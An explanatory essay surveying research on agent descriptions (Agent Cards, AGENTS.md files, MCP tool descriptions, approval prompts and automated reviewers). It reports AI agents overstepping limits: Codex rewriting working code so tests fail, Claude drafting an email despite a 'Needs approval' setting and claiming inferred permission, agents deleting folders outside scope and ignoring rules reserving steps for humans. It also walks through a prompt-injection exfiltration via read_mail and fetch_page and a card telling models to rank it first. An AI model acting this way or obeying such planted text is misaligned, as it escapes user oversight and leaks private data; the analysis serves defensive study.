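*SW-A²-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an orchestrator can assign work to agents using only their Agent Cards. Four coding agents turned 35 code repositories into A2A agents, each with a card. The orchestrator then received 186 tasks, already divided into steps, and had to assign each step to an agent. It assigned every step correctly in 65% to 72% of the tasks, depending on which coding agent had built the agents.

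Two of the failures show how a card's wording can affect which agent gets work. In one, an agent built on SpeechBrain, a general speech toolkit, had such a broad card that the orchestrator gave it work that belonged to an agent built on Spleeter, a program that separates vocals from music. Nobody had written the card to take work from a specialist. In the other, two chemistry agents had cards describing them both as a "Generic software agent", so the orchestrator could only guess between them. A provider that learned from these cases would make its card distinctive, and would also have a reason to make it broad.

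Chen and colleagues report that better skill descriptions were associated with better assignment of work. The evidence is weak because they compared only four coding agents. Codex's skill lists matched the experts' lists least closely, yet the orchestrator did slightly better with Codex's cards than with those from OpenHands.

The benchmark gives stronger evidence that a well-formed card is a poor guide to performance. Every coding agent produced a working agent with a valid card for all 35 repositories within three attempts. Yet the agents completed only 34% to 37% of the tasks that drew on a single repository.

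### What public Agent Cards contain

In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) searched 36.1 million registered web domains for Agent Cards and found 310 valid ones, about one for every 116,000 domains. The search would have missed cards in private registries and inside company networks, where much of A2A's business use may take place.

Two annotators independently labeled each card and settled their ten disagreements by discussion. They judged 282 cards benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The labels followed a list of ten kinds of manipulation. Some are meant to influence the orchestrator's choice through hidden instructions or unsupported boasts, others misrepresent what the agent can do, and the rest are meant to get past automated checks.

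The card that both annotators marked as malicious belongs to an agent called Einstein. Most of its description is ordinary marketing, with an accuracy figure and claims of unmatched features, but it also states that Einstein should be the "top recommendation" for certain kinds of request. A person would probably take this for clumsy advertising, but a model might follow it as an instruction. The sentence makes no factual claim about the agent, so an accuracy check alone would not reject it.

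The labels apply only to the text of the cards. The annotators didn't send the agents any work, and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues state that they did not verify how any agent behaves when it runs. An excellent agent may therefore have a suspicious card because of promotional wording, while a card that lists skills the agent doesn't have may be labeled benign if its wording is restrained. For example, "Renews any loan and sorts out fines" would almost certainly count as benign, even if Library Desk had never sorted out a fine.

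The study shows that open attempts to steer the reader were rare in public Agent Cards in 2026, and that about one card in eleven had language that made the annotators at least suspicious. We can't conclude from this that the other 91% are honest.

### Using models to judge the cards

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also tested whether language models could screen cards before an orchestrator reads them. They gave nine models the same instructions and three sets of cards. Here are four of the nine, on the real cards and on 260 that the researchers had a model invent to contain manipulation:

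| Judge | Caught, of 28 suspicious or malicious real cards | Wrongly flagged, of 282 benign real cards | Caught, of 260 invented cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 70.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 81.9% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 25.8% |

The nine models caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of the invented cards. The scoring was stricter than for the real cards, because a model got no credit for calling a malicious card merely suspicious. For cards that tried to influence the ranking, for example with exaggerated claims, the range was 17% to 86%.

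In the third test, the researchers added manipulation to real benign cards. GPT-5.5 caught 97% of the altered cards and wrongly flagged only one of the 60 originals. It did less well on the 310 cards the researchers left as they found them, where manipulation was rare. It flagged 39, and 14 of those were benign. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged about half of all the cards, which would make it nearly useless for automatically deciding which agents to admit.

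Even a better judge would assess only the wording of a description. If registries adopted this kind of screening, providers would have a reason to drop superlatives and instructions to the reader, which would be an improvement. But a false claim in plain language would still pass, and it would face less competition from exaggerated ones.

### What a signature proves

An A2A provider can sign its Agent Card by using a private key to compute a signature from the card's contents. A client then checks the signature with the matching public key. As long as the client knows whose key it is, a valid signature proves who published the card (its origin) and that nobody has changed the text since it was signed (its integrity).

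This helps if an attacker breaks into an honest provider's website and replaces the card, because the attacker can't produce a valid signature for the new text without the private key. It doesn't help if the provider is dishonest, because anyone can register a domain, publish a false card and give it a valid signature. If the library signed "Renews any loan and sorts out fines", the signature would prove only that the library had made the claim.

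A signature could still affect the incentive to overstate. A provider that has signed a false claim can't easily blame it on an impostor or on somebody who altered the card, so it may lose more if it's caught. A signature can therefore raise L in the inequality, but it doesn't raise p, because somebody still has to test the agent to discover that the claim is false.

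## AGENTS.md files as descriptions and as instructions

The people who write an AGENTS.md file have little reason to exaggerate, because the agents that read it work on the writers' own project. A different problem is that the file mixes descriptions with instructions, and only the descriptions can be true or false.

### Direction of fit

Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A description should match the world, while an instruction is meant to be followed so that the world matches it. Elizabeth Anscombe's classic example is a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if both include butter and the man bought margarine, he bought the wrong thing and the detective recorded the purchase incorrectly.

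In the library's AGENTS.md file, "Staff use it at the desk" is a description and "Do not edit anything in `migrations/`" is an instruction. Many lines are both. "Run `npm test` before committing" tells the agent to do something, but it also implies that the command exists and runs the right tests. So it can fail in two ways:

| What goes wrong | Role that fails | What needs fixing |
|---|---|---|
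| The command no longer exists, or runs the wrong tests | Description | The file |
| The command works, but the agent commits without running it | Instruction | The agent's behavior |

The outdated test command in pyflow was a failure of description rather than instruction, since the agents obeyed it in nearly every run. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports a similar problem in OpenAI's Codex repository. For 24 days in 2026, one of the repository's AGENTS.md files contained an instruction to update a document that had already been deleted.

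The wording of a line doesn't always show whether it is a description or an instruction. Xu and Wu's example is "Use print() for progress messages", which has the grammar of a command but may only record what the code did when somebody wrote the line. Suppose the team later switches to a logging library. The agent should copy the code if the line was a description, since it is now false, but follow the file if the line was an instruction, since the code now breaks it.

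Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the code consistently used one convention and the instruction file specified another. Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (running GPT-6 Sol) each added a feature to every project twice. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway. In one reply it listed the existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault. It followed the file less than half the time on two of the 16 kinds of convention: how to store money and how to handle configuration.

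Codex went further in 20 of its 80 runs, treating the file's outdated description as an order and rewriting existing code to match it. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two sources reach the model. The model receives the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions so that text planted in a web page can't redirect them. When Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's own instruction file giving existing code precedence over documentation, the agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices and rewrote nothing.

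That sentence helps when the file is out of date, as it was in all 40 projects. But if a team had just decided to replace `print` with logging, the file would contain the new rule while the repository still contained the old code. An agent given Xu and Wu's sentence would probably keep copying the old code.

### How the file reaches the agent

The software around the model usually loads the file before work starts. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces the prompt that Codex gives its model, which explains the procedure:

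1. Codex takes the AGENTS.md files in its working folder and in each folder above it, up to the root of the repository, and includes their text in the model's context.
2. Each file applies to everything in its own folder, including subfolders. The model must obey every AGENTS.md file that covers a file it changes.
3. If two of them conflict, the more deeply nested one takes precedence.
4. Direct instructions from the user, the developer or the system prompt take precedence over all of them.

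Suppose the root AGENTS.md file in the library's repository says "Run `pnpm test` before committing", and the one in `online/` says "Run `pnpm test:online` before committing". An agent that edits only `online/` should run the second command. If Codex started in the root folder, though, it would have loaded only the root file, and the model would have to find the other one itself. A user who typed "skip the tests for now" would override both.

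These rules are also written in prose, and the model has to apply them. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, tested which source models follow when rules conflict, using nine older models and four artificial conflicts. On average, project files tied with the user's instructions and the system prompt, and all three took priority over tool descriptions. Individual models varied, but the averages don't show that the user's request reliably comes first.

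Agents also differ in which files they load. Griffiths (2026) notes in *Measuring AGENTS.md* that Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, not AGENTS.md, by default, so a team has to import one file into the other or link them. To know what an agent has read, a person therefore needs to know which agent the team uses.

Griffiths cites OpenAI's documentation, which says that Codex cuts off the combined instructions from AGENTS.md files at 32 KiB unless the user changes the limit. Most files are far shorter than that, which is roughly 5,000 words, but a large project with several nested files could reach the limit. A person who opened those files would see all the text, including the part that the model never received.

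Rules that the software doesn't load may have almost no effect. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on projects with policies for AI-written contributions. Without a reminder, the agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs.

### What the files contain

In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 context files from 1,925 public repositories: 922 CLAUDE.md files, 694 AGENTS.md files and 687 instruction files for GitHub Copilot. They took only files in the root folder, from repositories that had at least five stars and where agents had already contributed code. The median AGENTS.md file had about 336 words, compared with 485 for CLAUDE.md and 535 for Copilot's files.

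The researchers then sorted the contents of 332 of the files into 16 categories. These are categories of topic, and most topics can produce both descriptions and instructions, as these invented lines for the library show:

| Category | Share of files | As a description | As an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% | "The full test suite takes 20 minutes." | "Run `pnpm test` before committing." |
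| Implementation details | 70.8% | "Due dates are in UTC." | "Store all due dates in UTC." |
| Architecture | 68.1% | "Both apps share one database." | "Put new database code in `core/`." |
| Development process | 65.1% | "Releases go out on Mondays." | "Use one branch per change." |
| Build and run | 63.0% | "The build needs Node 24." | "Build with `pnpm build`." |
| Security | 14.8% | "The logs are public." | "Never log a member's address." |

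Performance was about as rare as security, at 14.5%. The typical file therefore has much more about how to work on the project than about what could go wrong. An agent whose file has no security section may still get security rules from its system prompt or from the user.

### How readable they are

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues describe the files as difficult to read. They base this on the Flesch Reading Ease score, which goes down as sentences and words get longer:

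```
score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)
```

Plain English scores between 60 and 70. The median was 51 for AGENTS.md, 44 for Copilot's files and 42 for CLAUDE.md.

These scores are weak evidence. One of the researchers rated 100 files as easy, normal or hard without seeing the scores, and the ratings barely correlated with them (0.19, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Files with "easy" scores were mostly short bullet points full of commands, which the formula treats as short words, while files with "hard" scores often had the fullest explanations of how the project worked. A list of commands could therefore score well but teach a newcomer little, and a developer on the project might have no trouble with a file scored "difficult".

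### How often maintainers edit them

The AGENTS.md website advises maintainers to treat the file as "living documentation", and many do. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that 59.4% of AGENTS.md files and 67.0% of CLAUDE.md files had more than one commit (a saved set of changes). The median gap between commits to an AGENTS.md file was about 22 hours. In a sample of 100 later edits to context files, 92 added, changed or removed instructions rather than just tidying the text.

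But maintainers add much more than they remove. Of those 100 edits, 66 added instructions, 32 revised existing ones and only 19 deleted any. A frequently edited file can therefore still contain old lines that nobody has checked, like the test command in pyflow.

Companies may edit their files less. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that 73.8% of AI configuration files in company repositories never changed after their first commit. That figure also covers settings, reusable commands and definitions of specialized agents, which may need fewer edits than a general instruction file. The study followed the repositories for only about 14 months, so some files had little time to change.

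### Whether the files improve results

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, built a benchmark called CTXBENCH to test whether context files help agents complete real programming tasks. It has 138 tasks from 12 Python repositories whose developers had written such files. Each agent attempted every task once without a context file, once with a file that a model had generated and once with the developers' own file. Hidden tests decided whether the agent had succeeded:

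| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Neither kind of file made a statistically significant difference compared with no file, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones, by about four percentage points (p = 0.038). On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an older benchmark of popular repositories, generated files changed the average success rate by about half a point. The effect on cost was clearer. Generated files raised it by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBENCH, and the developers' files raised it by about 19%.

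The paper's conclusion seems to have softened between versions. In May 2026, McMillan's *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* cited it as reporting that context files tend to reduce task success. The cited paper's latest version reports no significant effect in either direction.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result with newer models. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks from three Python projects and Codex attempted 17, with three runs of each task in each condition. One condition had no context file, one always included the full AGENTS.md file, and one let the agent look things up in a set of reference pages:

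| Agent | No file | Full file | Pages to look up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

None of these differences was significant, but the study is small. Khatri calculates that it would have detected even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks. The study on its own therefore can't rule out a useful gain. It is mostly useful for its close look at why the agents failed.

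Griffiths measured effort rather than success. GitHub's Copilot agent did two tasks in one repository, with and without a 12-line AGENTS.md file. After one run in each condition, the file seemed to make the harder task 44% slower and 41% more expensive. But when Griffiths ran each condition five times and compared the medians, the file reduced the time by 27% on the easier task and by about a tenth on the harder one.

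The reversal is a good reason to distrust single runs, including a developer's impression after trying a new file once. But five runs are few, and a difference of a tenth could easily be chance when one pair of runs differed so much in the opposite direction. The article also appeared on the website of the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the format.

Khatri cites another study, by Lulla and colleagues, in which AGENTS.md files reduced running time and output. The evidence on effort is therefore mixed, and the effect may depend on what the file contains. Instructions to add more tests will increase the agent's work, while instructions to keep changes small may reduce it.

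Denisov-Blanch and colleagues studied code quality over a longer period, in open-source projects where agents were the first AI tool. After the projects adopted agents, a measure of code complexity rose by 53% in those without AI configuration files and by 27% in those with them. The files may not have caused this difference, because teams that write them may be more careful in general, and some teams may have added them after adopting agents.

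*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that random rules improved a coding agent's performance as much as expert-curated ones. If that holds more widely, a maintainer whose agent does better with an AGENTS.md file can't conclude that the agent needed the particular facts or rules in it.

### How agents can obey without solving more tasks

The files changed how agents worked in CTXBENCH, even though they didn't improve the results. Agents used `uv`, a tool for managing Python projects, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Some of this gap exists because projects mention the tools they already use. But agents with a file also ran more tests, searched more of the code and used more project-specific tools than the same agents without one.

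A rule improves the success rate only if the agent follows it and following it turns a failure into a success. Suppose agents follow a rule 90% of the time, and following it would turn a failure into a success on one task in 50. Even with such high compliance, the success rate rises by only 0.9 × 2%, or 1.8 percentage points. An experiment with 138 tasks would probably be too small to detect that gain.

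Many rules can't turn a failed task into a successful one. Running the tests more often shows an agent that its code is wrong, but the agent still has to work out how to fix it. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the testing sections from generated files, GPT-5.2's costs fell significantly on both benchmarks, with no significant change in its success rate.

The file may also repeat what the agent could find elsewhere. Most of the generated files contained an overview of the repository, but these overviews did not help agents reach the relevant code in fewer steps. When the researchers deleted the project's other documentation, generated files raised success by 2.7% on average. An AGENTS.md file may therefore be most useful in projects with little other documentation.

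Khatri examined tasks that agents had nearly solved and found that the agents lacked skill rather than information about the project. In one task, the code needed to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that waited for a request to fail and then tried again. Nothing in the project's AGENTS.md file would have corrected this. In repeated runs of two such tasks, adding the file never turned a consistent failure into a pass.

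In an October 2026 experiment reported in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), Codex's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7% when it followed a general rule that conflicted with the assigned tasks. Three other agents' scores barely changed.

The hidden tests also don't measure everything the files are for. If a library's developers want all dates in UTC, an agent that follows the rule saves them a correction later, but a test of whether the loan gets renewed may pass either way. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that context files are useful for specifying unusual coding practices. Their results are evidence against using the files to raise success rates, but they provide much less evidence about whether the files help a team get code in the form it wants.

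### The file as a forecast of what the agent will do

A person might read an AGENTS.md file to predict how an agent will behave. For a line such as "Run `npm test` before committing", there are two different numbers to consider:

```
how often the forecast is right:   P(agent runs the tests | the line is in the file)
what the line contributes:         P(agent runs the tests | line)  −  P(agent runs the tests | no line)
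```

A prediction based on a line in AGENTS.md can be right even if the line has no effect on the agent. In Griffiths' test, the agent never touched the project's protected install script or its build configuration, whether or not it had the AGENTS.md file. Someone who saw only the runs with the file might have thought the file was the reason.

Huang and colleagues tried to separate the two numbers. They gave 12 models realistic coding tasks, each with many rules placed in project files, system prompts and other sources. The models followed between 72% and 86% of the rules overall, and between 66% and 79% of the rules that went against what models tend to do without instructions. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model judged most of the cases, and it agreed with human judges only 69% of the time in an earlier check.

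An agent can follow each rule in a file most of the time and still rarely follow all of them. If it follows each of ten rules 80% of the time, and the failures are independent, it follows all ten in only about 11% of runs (0.8¹⁰). Real failures probably cluster, which would raise that figure, but a reader should still expect an agent to break at least one rule in a long file.

McMillan found that compliance can also change during a session. McMillan instructed Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, which it never did without being told. Over 1,650 sessions, the length of the instruction file (25 to 500 lines) and the position of the rule made no detectable difference to compliance. But the odds that the agent added the comment fell by about 5.6% with each further function, although the decline was uneven. Compliance also differed by 26 percentage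 points between two of the tasks. The instruction therefore predicted the agent's behavior better on some tasks than on others, and usually better near the start of a session.

In the study of contribution policies, compliance also depended on the kind of rule. Agents sometimes followed rules to disclose that AI had written the code or to verify the code. None of the four agents followed rules to withhold a contribution or leave a step to a human. Reminders made no difference to the rule about leaving a step to a human, though each agent had only nine or ten valid runs. A person reading such a rule would probably have expected it to stop these agents.

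Descriptions can also help predict behavior. The AGENTS.md file for opshin, one of Khatri's three projects, includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that file, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7, and finished about a quarter sooner. The comparison covers only a handful of tasks, and Codex showed no such effect, but an agent could plausibly treat a fact about the tests as advice about when to run them.

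Whether a line in an AGENTS.md file accurately describes the existing code is also separate from whether it predicts what agents will write. In Xu and Wu's projects, "Use print() for progress messages" would have misled readers about how the existing code worked, but it would have correctly predicted most of what the agents wrote next.

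## What a person can learn from the text

What a person can learn from a description depends on what else they can look at and how much time they have. Three people might read about the library's system. A member has to approve a call to `renew_loan`. A developer reviews the repository, which contains the server's code and an AGENTS.md file. An outside auditor has to judge whether the library's agents do what the library tells the public. The text is legible to each of them only if it reaches them in time, they understand it, it covers what matters, it is currently true, and they could find out if it were false.

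### The case for readable text

The best argument for these descriptions is that the alternative gives a person less to read. Some agents use software by looking at the screen and clicking, as a person would. Nobody writes a list of operations for such an agent, because it can do whatever the screen allows. Visual Studio Code's *Use tools with agents* describes a feature of this kind, which can read and change content in other applications on the computer. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried ChatGPT's agent mode, which controlled a remote browser, and found no way to set permissions for the agent. It opened Gmail freely, although ChatGPT needed permission to do so outside that mode.

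"Renews a library loan for 14 days" is much better than this. The member can read it without training, and the auditor can search a thousand such descriptions for the word "payment". Administrators can also compare versions. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, a company's ChatGPT workspace keeps a frozen copy of the tools an administrator approved. When the administrator fetches an update, ChatGPT marks what has changed in each existing tool and leaves new tools switched off. If the developer notices that the fee is missing, they can add it in one sentence.

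The model also takes this text as input before it acts, so a person who reads the description sees part of what led to the model's choice, rather than an explanation written afterwards. In Hasan and colleagues' finance example, a reader could find out why the model fetched years of unwanted prices by looking at the tool's description. Even a false description can help in this way, because it may be the reason a model picked the wrong tool.

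A false description also gives a critic something to test. Shi and colleagues could catch the trading tool's missing confirmation prompt only because its developer had written that the tool had one.

### What hosts show

What a user can learn from the text depends a lot on the host. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* examined Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop in 2025 and found two ways of listing MCP servers. A short list shows each server's name, its connection status and an on-off switch. A full list adds every tool, with its description and parameters. By default, the hosts asked the user to confirm each call, but users could let all or selected tools run automatically. With each call, the hosts showed the tool's name, inputs and result, sometimes only after the user clicked. The description was in the full list, which a user would normally open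 when setting up a server rather than when approving a call.

In late 2026, products still differ in what they show users about a tool. The approval prompt in Kiro, Amazon's coding application, describes the tool and its purpose. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* explains that users can open a list of every function in a connected service, with a description and an "Always allow" switch beside each one, so they can see the description when they give standing permission. Visual Studio Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* tells users to review the tool's name and inputs. In ChatGPT's developer mode, users can see the full inputs and outputs with one click, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*. In March 2026, no MCP client displayed annotations in its approval prompts, as Model Context Protocol reported.

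An approval prompt can even omit the tool call's inputs. In July 2026, a Cursor user wanted to check a database command before allowing it, but the prompt showed only the tool's name and the buttons to allow or deny the call. In *Reading content of mcp tool calls*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a staff member confirmed that a recent change had removed the inputs. The suggested workaround was to have the agent write out the command in the chat before calling the tool. This gives the user something to read, but it comes from the same model whose call the user is trying to check.

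Users can also approve a tool before its description exists. For example, a GitLab setting approves "all current and future tools" from a server.

Many users are no longer asked to approve most calls. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from 14 August, new sessions on most paid plans would have a model review each call instead of asking the user. In October, Anthropic extended this default to most of its Claude apps. Cursor's *Run Modes* recommends a similar mode for most people. Visual Studio Code still uses manual approval by default.

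The developer can find the text more reliably, because the descriptions are in the repository next to the code. But a project may also connect to other companies' servers, and a client has to fetch those descriptions. The auditor needs the text as it was when the agent acted, which may differ from a tool list fetched today. Records of what happened can help. For instance, companies on ChatGPT's enterprise plans can retrieve their users' conversations, including ones that used connected tools.

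### Do people read approval prompts?

No study here measured whether ordinary users read or understand the descriptions of MCP tools. The nearest evidence is about approval prompts.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Careful reading is probably rarer than this, because the answers are self-reported and most people would like to think they read carefully. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 people for a different experiment. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away.

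Users of Anthropic's Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research company give 1,053 paid testers a coding job in which one prompt, partway through, contained a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

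Most testers approved a plainly dangerous command that was on the screen when they decided. They didn't know that the researchers had changed only the text of the prompt and that nothing dangerous would run. The testers had little to lose in a test environment, and people probably take more care with their own files. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing manual prompts with its own product. Still, the fall during a session suggests that repetition reduces attention.

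Plainer language may not solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The prompts described each action in everyday words, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or deny each action allowed 40% of these. For example, 30 allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 12 allowed the agent to read private messages.

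These approvals aren't necessarily mistakes. Somebody may understand the offer of $12 travel insurance and want it. But another group of 35 people first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of these actions than the people who had decided on every action one at a time. Yan recruited some participants separately, so the comparison isn't fully randomized. People in every group reported a high degree of control.

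How closely people read a request also depends on what it appears to do. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they take more care with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 98.1% were more willing to allow read-only access. This is sensible, but it works badly when a tool has side effects that its description doesn't mention. If "Convert local PDF file to Markdown" sounds harmless, the user is less likely to look closely at the call that uploads a contract.

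The developers in that study mostly learned what agents do from other evidence. In the survey, 73.9% said they review the agent's changes by hand, and 67.0% said they check its logs or reasoning. When asked about what goes on underneath, one interviewee said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". A developer can learn much more about what an agent did from a list of changed files than from the description of the tool that changed them.

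### Do a person and a model understand the same thing?

People and models can read the same sentence and come away with different ideas of what a tool does. Yan tested this with 120 MCP tools, many of them chosen because they were ambiguous or could do serious damage. Three people labeled what each tool could do (read, delete, send, spend and so on), using only its name, description and schema. They agreed with each other well, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Sonnet 5 then labeled the tools from the same text. Yan used 20 of them to refine its instructions and the other 100 for the test:

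| What had to match | Model agreed with the people |
|---|---|
| The tool's main action | 90.0% |
| Every action the tool can take | 69.0% |
| The kind of sensitive data involved | 77.8% |
| Whether it affects anything outside the user's own environment | 86.9% |

The model and the people usually agreed on what a tool is for, but disagreed more often about what else it can do. If the description of `renew_loan` included "posts an accrual to the patron ledger", a person and a model would both label it as changing a record, but perhaps only one would add that it spends money.

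Yan also had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, and five of them got different action labels in different runs. Ten clear tools got the same labels every time. A person who reads a vague description therefore can't assume that the model will interpret it the same way each time.

The labelers didn't have to decide whether to use a tool, and they worked from written definitions that ordinary users wouldn't have. The experiments on praise are closer to real use. Wang's phrases, such as "world-class", contain no information about what a tool does, but they changed which tool the models picked. So a person may understand every word of a description and still not expect its effect on the model.

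### When true descriptions add up to something dangerous

A description covers a tool, but a user often needs to know about a particular call or a whole session. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user lets an agent search files for pricing data and chooses "Always Allow". Later the agent searches the user's entire home folder with the same tool, whose description is equally true of both searches.

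The problem is worse when tools work together. Suppose the library member's assistant has two tools, which an honest developer has described accurately:

- `read_mail`: "Returns messages from the user's inbox that match a search."
- `fetch_page`: "Returns the text of the web page at a given address."

Neither tool can send an email or delete anything. But together they can give a stranger the member's private data:

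1. The stranger emails the member. The message includes a line asking any AI assistant to find the latest login code in the inbox and open `stranger.example/?c=` followed by the code.
2. The member asks for a summary of the day's mail. The agent calls `read_mail`, and the stranger's line enters the model's context.
3. The model mistakes the line for part of its task and calls `read_mail` again to find the code.
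4. It calls `fetch_page` with the stranger's address and the code.
5. The stranger's server records the address, including the code, and returns an ordinary web page.

Model Context Protocol explains such attacks with what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content from strangers and a way to communicate with the outside. Here each tool has two of the three:

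```
read_mail:   { private data, strangers' content }
fetch_page:  { strangers' content, outside communication }
together:    { private data, strangers' content, outside communication }
```

The developer of `fetch_page` could improve its description by adding that the tool sends the full address to the website. But the tool also does this when the agent looks up the weather, so the description wouldn't distinguish harmless uses from dangerous ones. The danger comes from having `read_mail` in the same session, and the developer of `fetch_page` can't know whether it will be there. Developers also couldn't write warnings for every combination. Visual Studio Code allows up to 128 tools in one request, which makes 8,128 possible pairs, and some attacks need three tools.

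The risk also depends on the model, so the same tools with the same descriptions can be much safer with one model than with another. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 attacks of this general kind, in which hidden text is meant to redirect an agent. With no reviewer or approval prompts, an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

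The member could stop the attack at the fourth step, if the prompt includes the address and the member notices the code in it. But both tools look read-only, and people approve read-only requests most readily. A developer who reviews only the mail server's repository won't see the problem, because half of it is in somebody else's software. The auditor can find it, but needs to know which tools each session had, because reading the descriptions one server at a time isn't enough.

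### Who could find out that a description is false?

About 13% of the tools in Shi and colleagues' data had descriptions that didn't match their code, so a reader can't assume that a description is true and needs something to compare it with.

The member can check very little, since the first sign of an undisclosed fee may be the bill. The developer can read the function on the library's own server, run it on a test account and correct the text, but can't inspect the main system that the server calls if another company runs it. The auditor could check the most, because they may be able to demand code, test accounts and billing records from everyone involved.

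The auditor's advantage comes from access to all this other evidence. An auditor who had only an outside company's Agent Card would be no better placed than the member. So the people who can best tell whether a description is true are the ones who depend on it least. They can use it as an index to the system and a list of claims to test, while the member has to take it on trust.

### Letting somebody else do the reading

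That might be acceptable if someone trustworthy reads the text on the member's behalf. Platforms already do some of this. OpenAI says it may reject an app if a tool's behavior is "unclear or incomplete from its description", and it forbids descriptions meant to make the model favor one app over another. A company's administrator can also review a server once for thousands of employees.

Models can read far more than any administrator. In Anthropic's experiment, human testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The reviewer blocked 800 that a person had approved, and people blocked only six that it had allowed. Its performance didn't decline over a long session.

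The objection is that users now have to trust the reviewer instead of the description. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* warns that its reviewing model wrongly allows some actions and wrongly stops others, and calls it "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". Users may not even know when a model is deciding for them. Michael and Roesner set Claude's permission for an email tool to "Needs approval", but Claude still created a draft without asking. The browser's records marked the call as not requiring approval. Asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. The researchers argue that such designs appear to give users control while reducing the control they actually have.

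A reviewer may also check for something other than what the user wants to know. Li and colleagues collected 50 real agent sessions with 1,435 tool calls and identified 291 calls that went beyond what the user had authorized. In one, an agent working in one project's folder deleted a folder in another project. When the researchers replayed the sessions through Claude Code's automatic reviewer, it stopped six of the 291 calls. Li and colleagues chose the definition of a violation and built a competing system around it, so the comparison was bound to favor them. They also tested an earlier version than the one Anthropic made the default in August. But they fairly attribute the poor result to the reviewer's focus on operations that are dangerous in themselves. Deleting a folder is often fine, and whether it was fine here depended on what this user had agreed to.

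A reviewer that reads only the description will miss a plausible lie, as the models that screened Agent Cards did. Yan built a program that sorts tools by their likely consequences and applies the user's rules to them. The program works from each tool's name, description and schema, so `renew_loan`, with its undisclosed fee, would pass a rule against spending money. In a simulation with ordinary, honest descriptions, the program still let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

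Still, moving trust to a reviewer can be an improvement if outsiders can test the reviewer. Measuring one company's reviewer on a thousand known cases is easier than checking every developer's descriptions. Anthropic let Apollo Research, a safety organization, attack its reviewer with artificial cases, and the share of cases the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. Publishing such figures makes the reviewer more accountable, though most of the evidence so far comes from the company that sells it. The figures don't make the tools more legible to the member, who may be safer without knowing any more about what `renew_loan` does.

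### What happened with privacy labels

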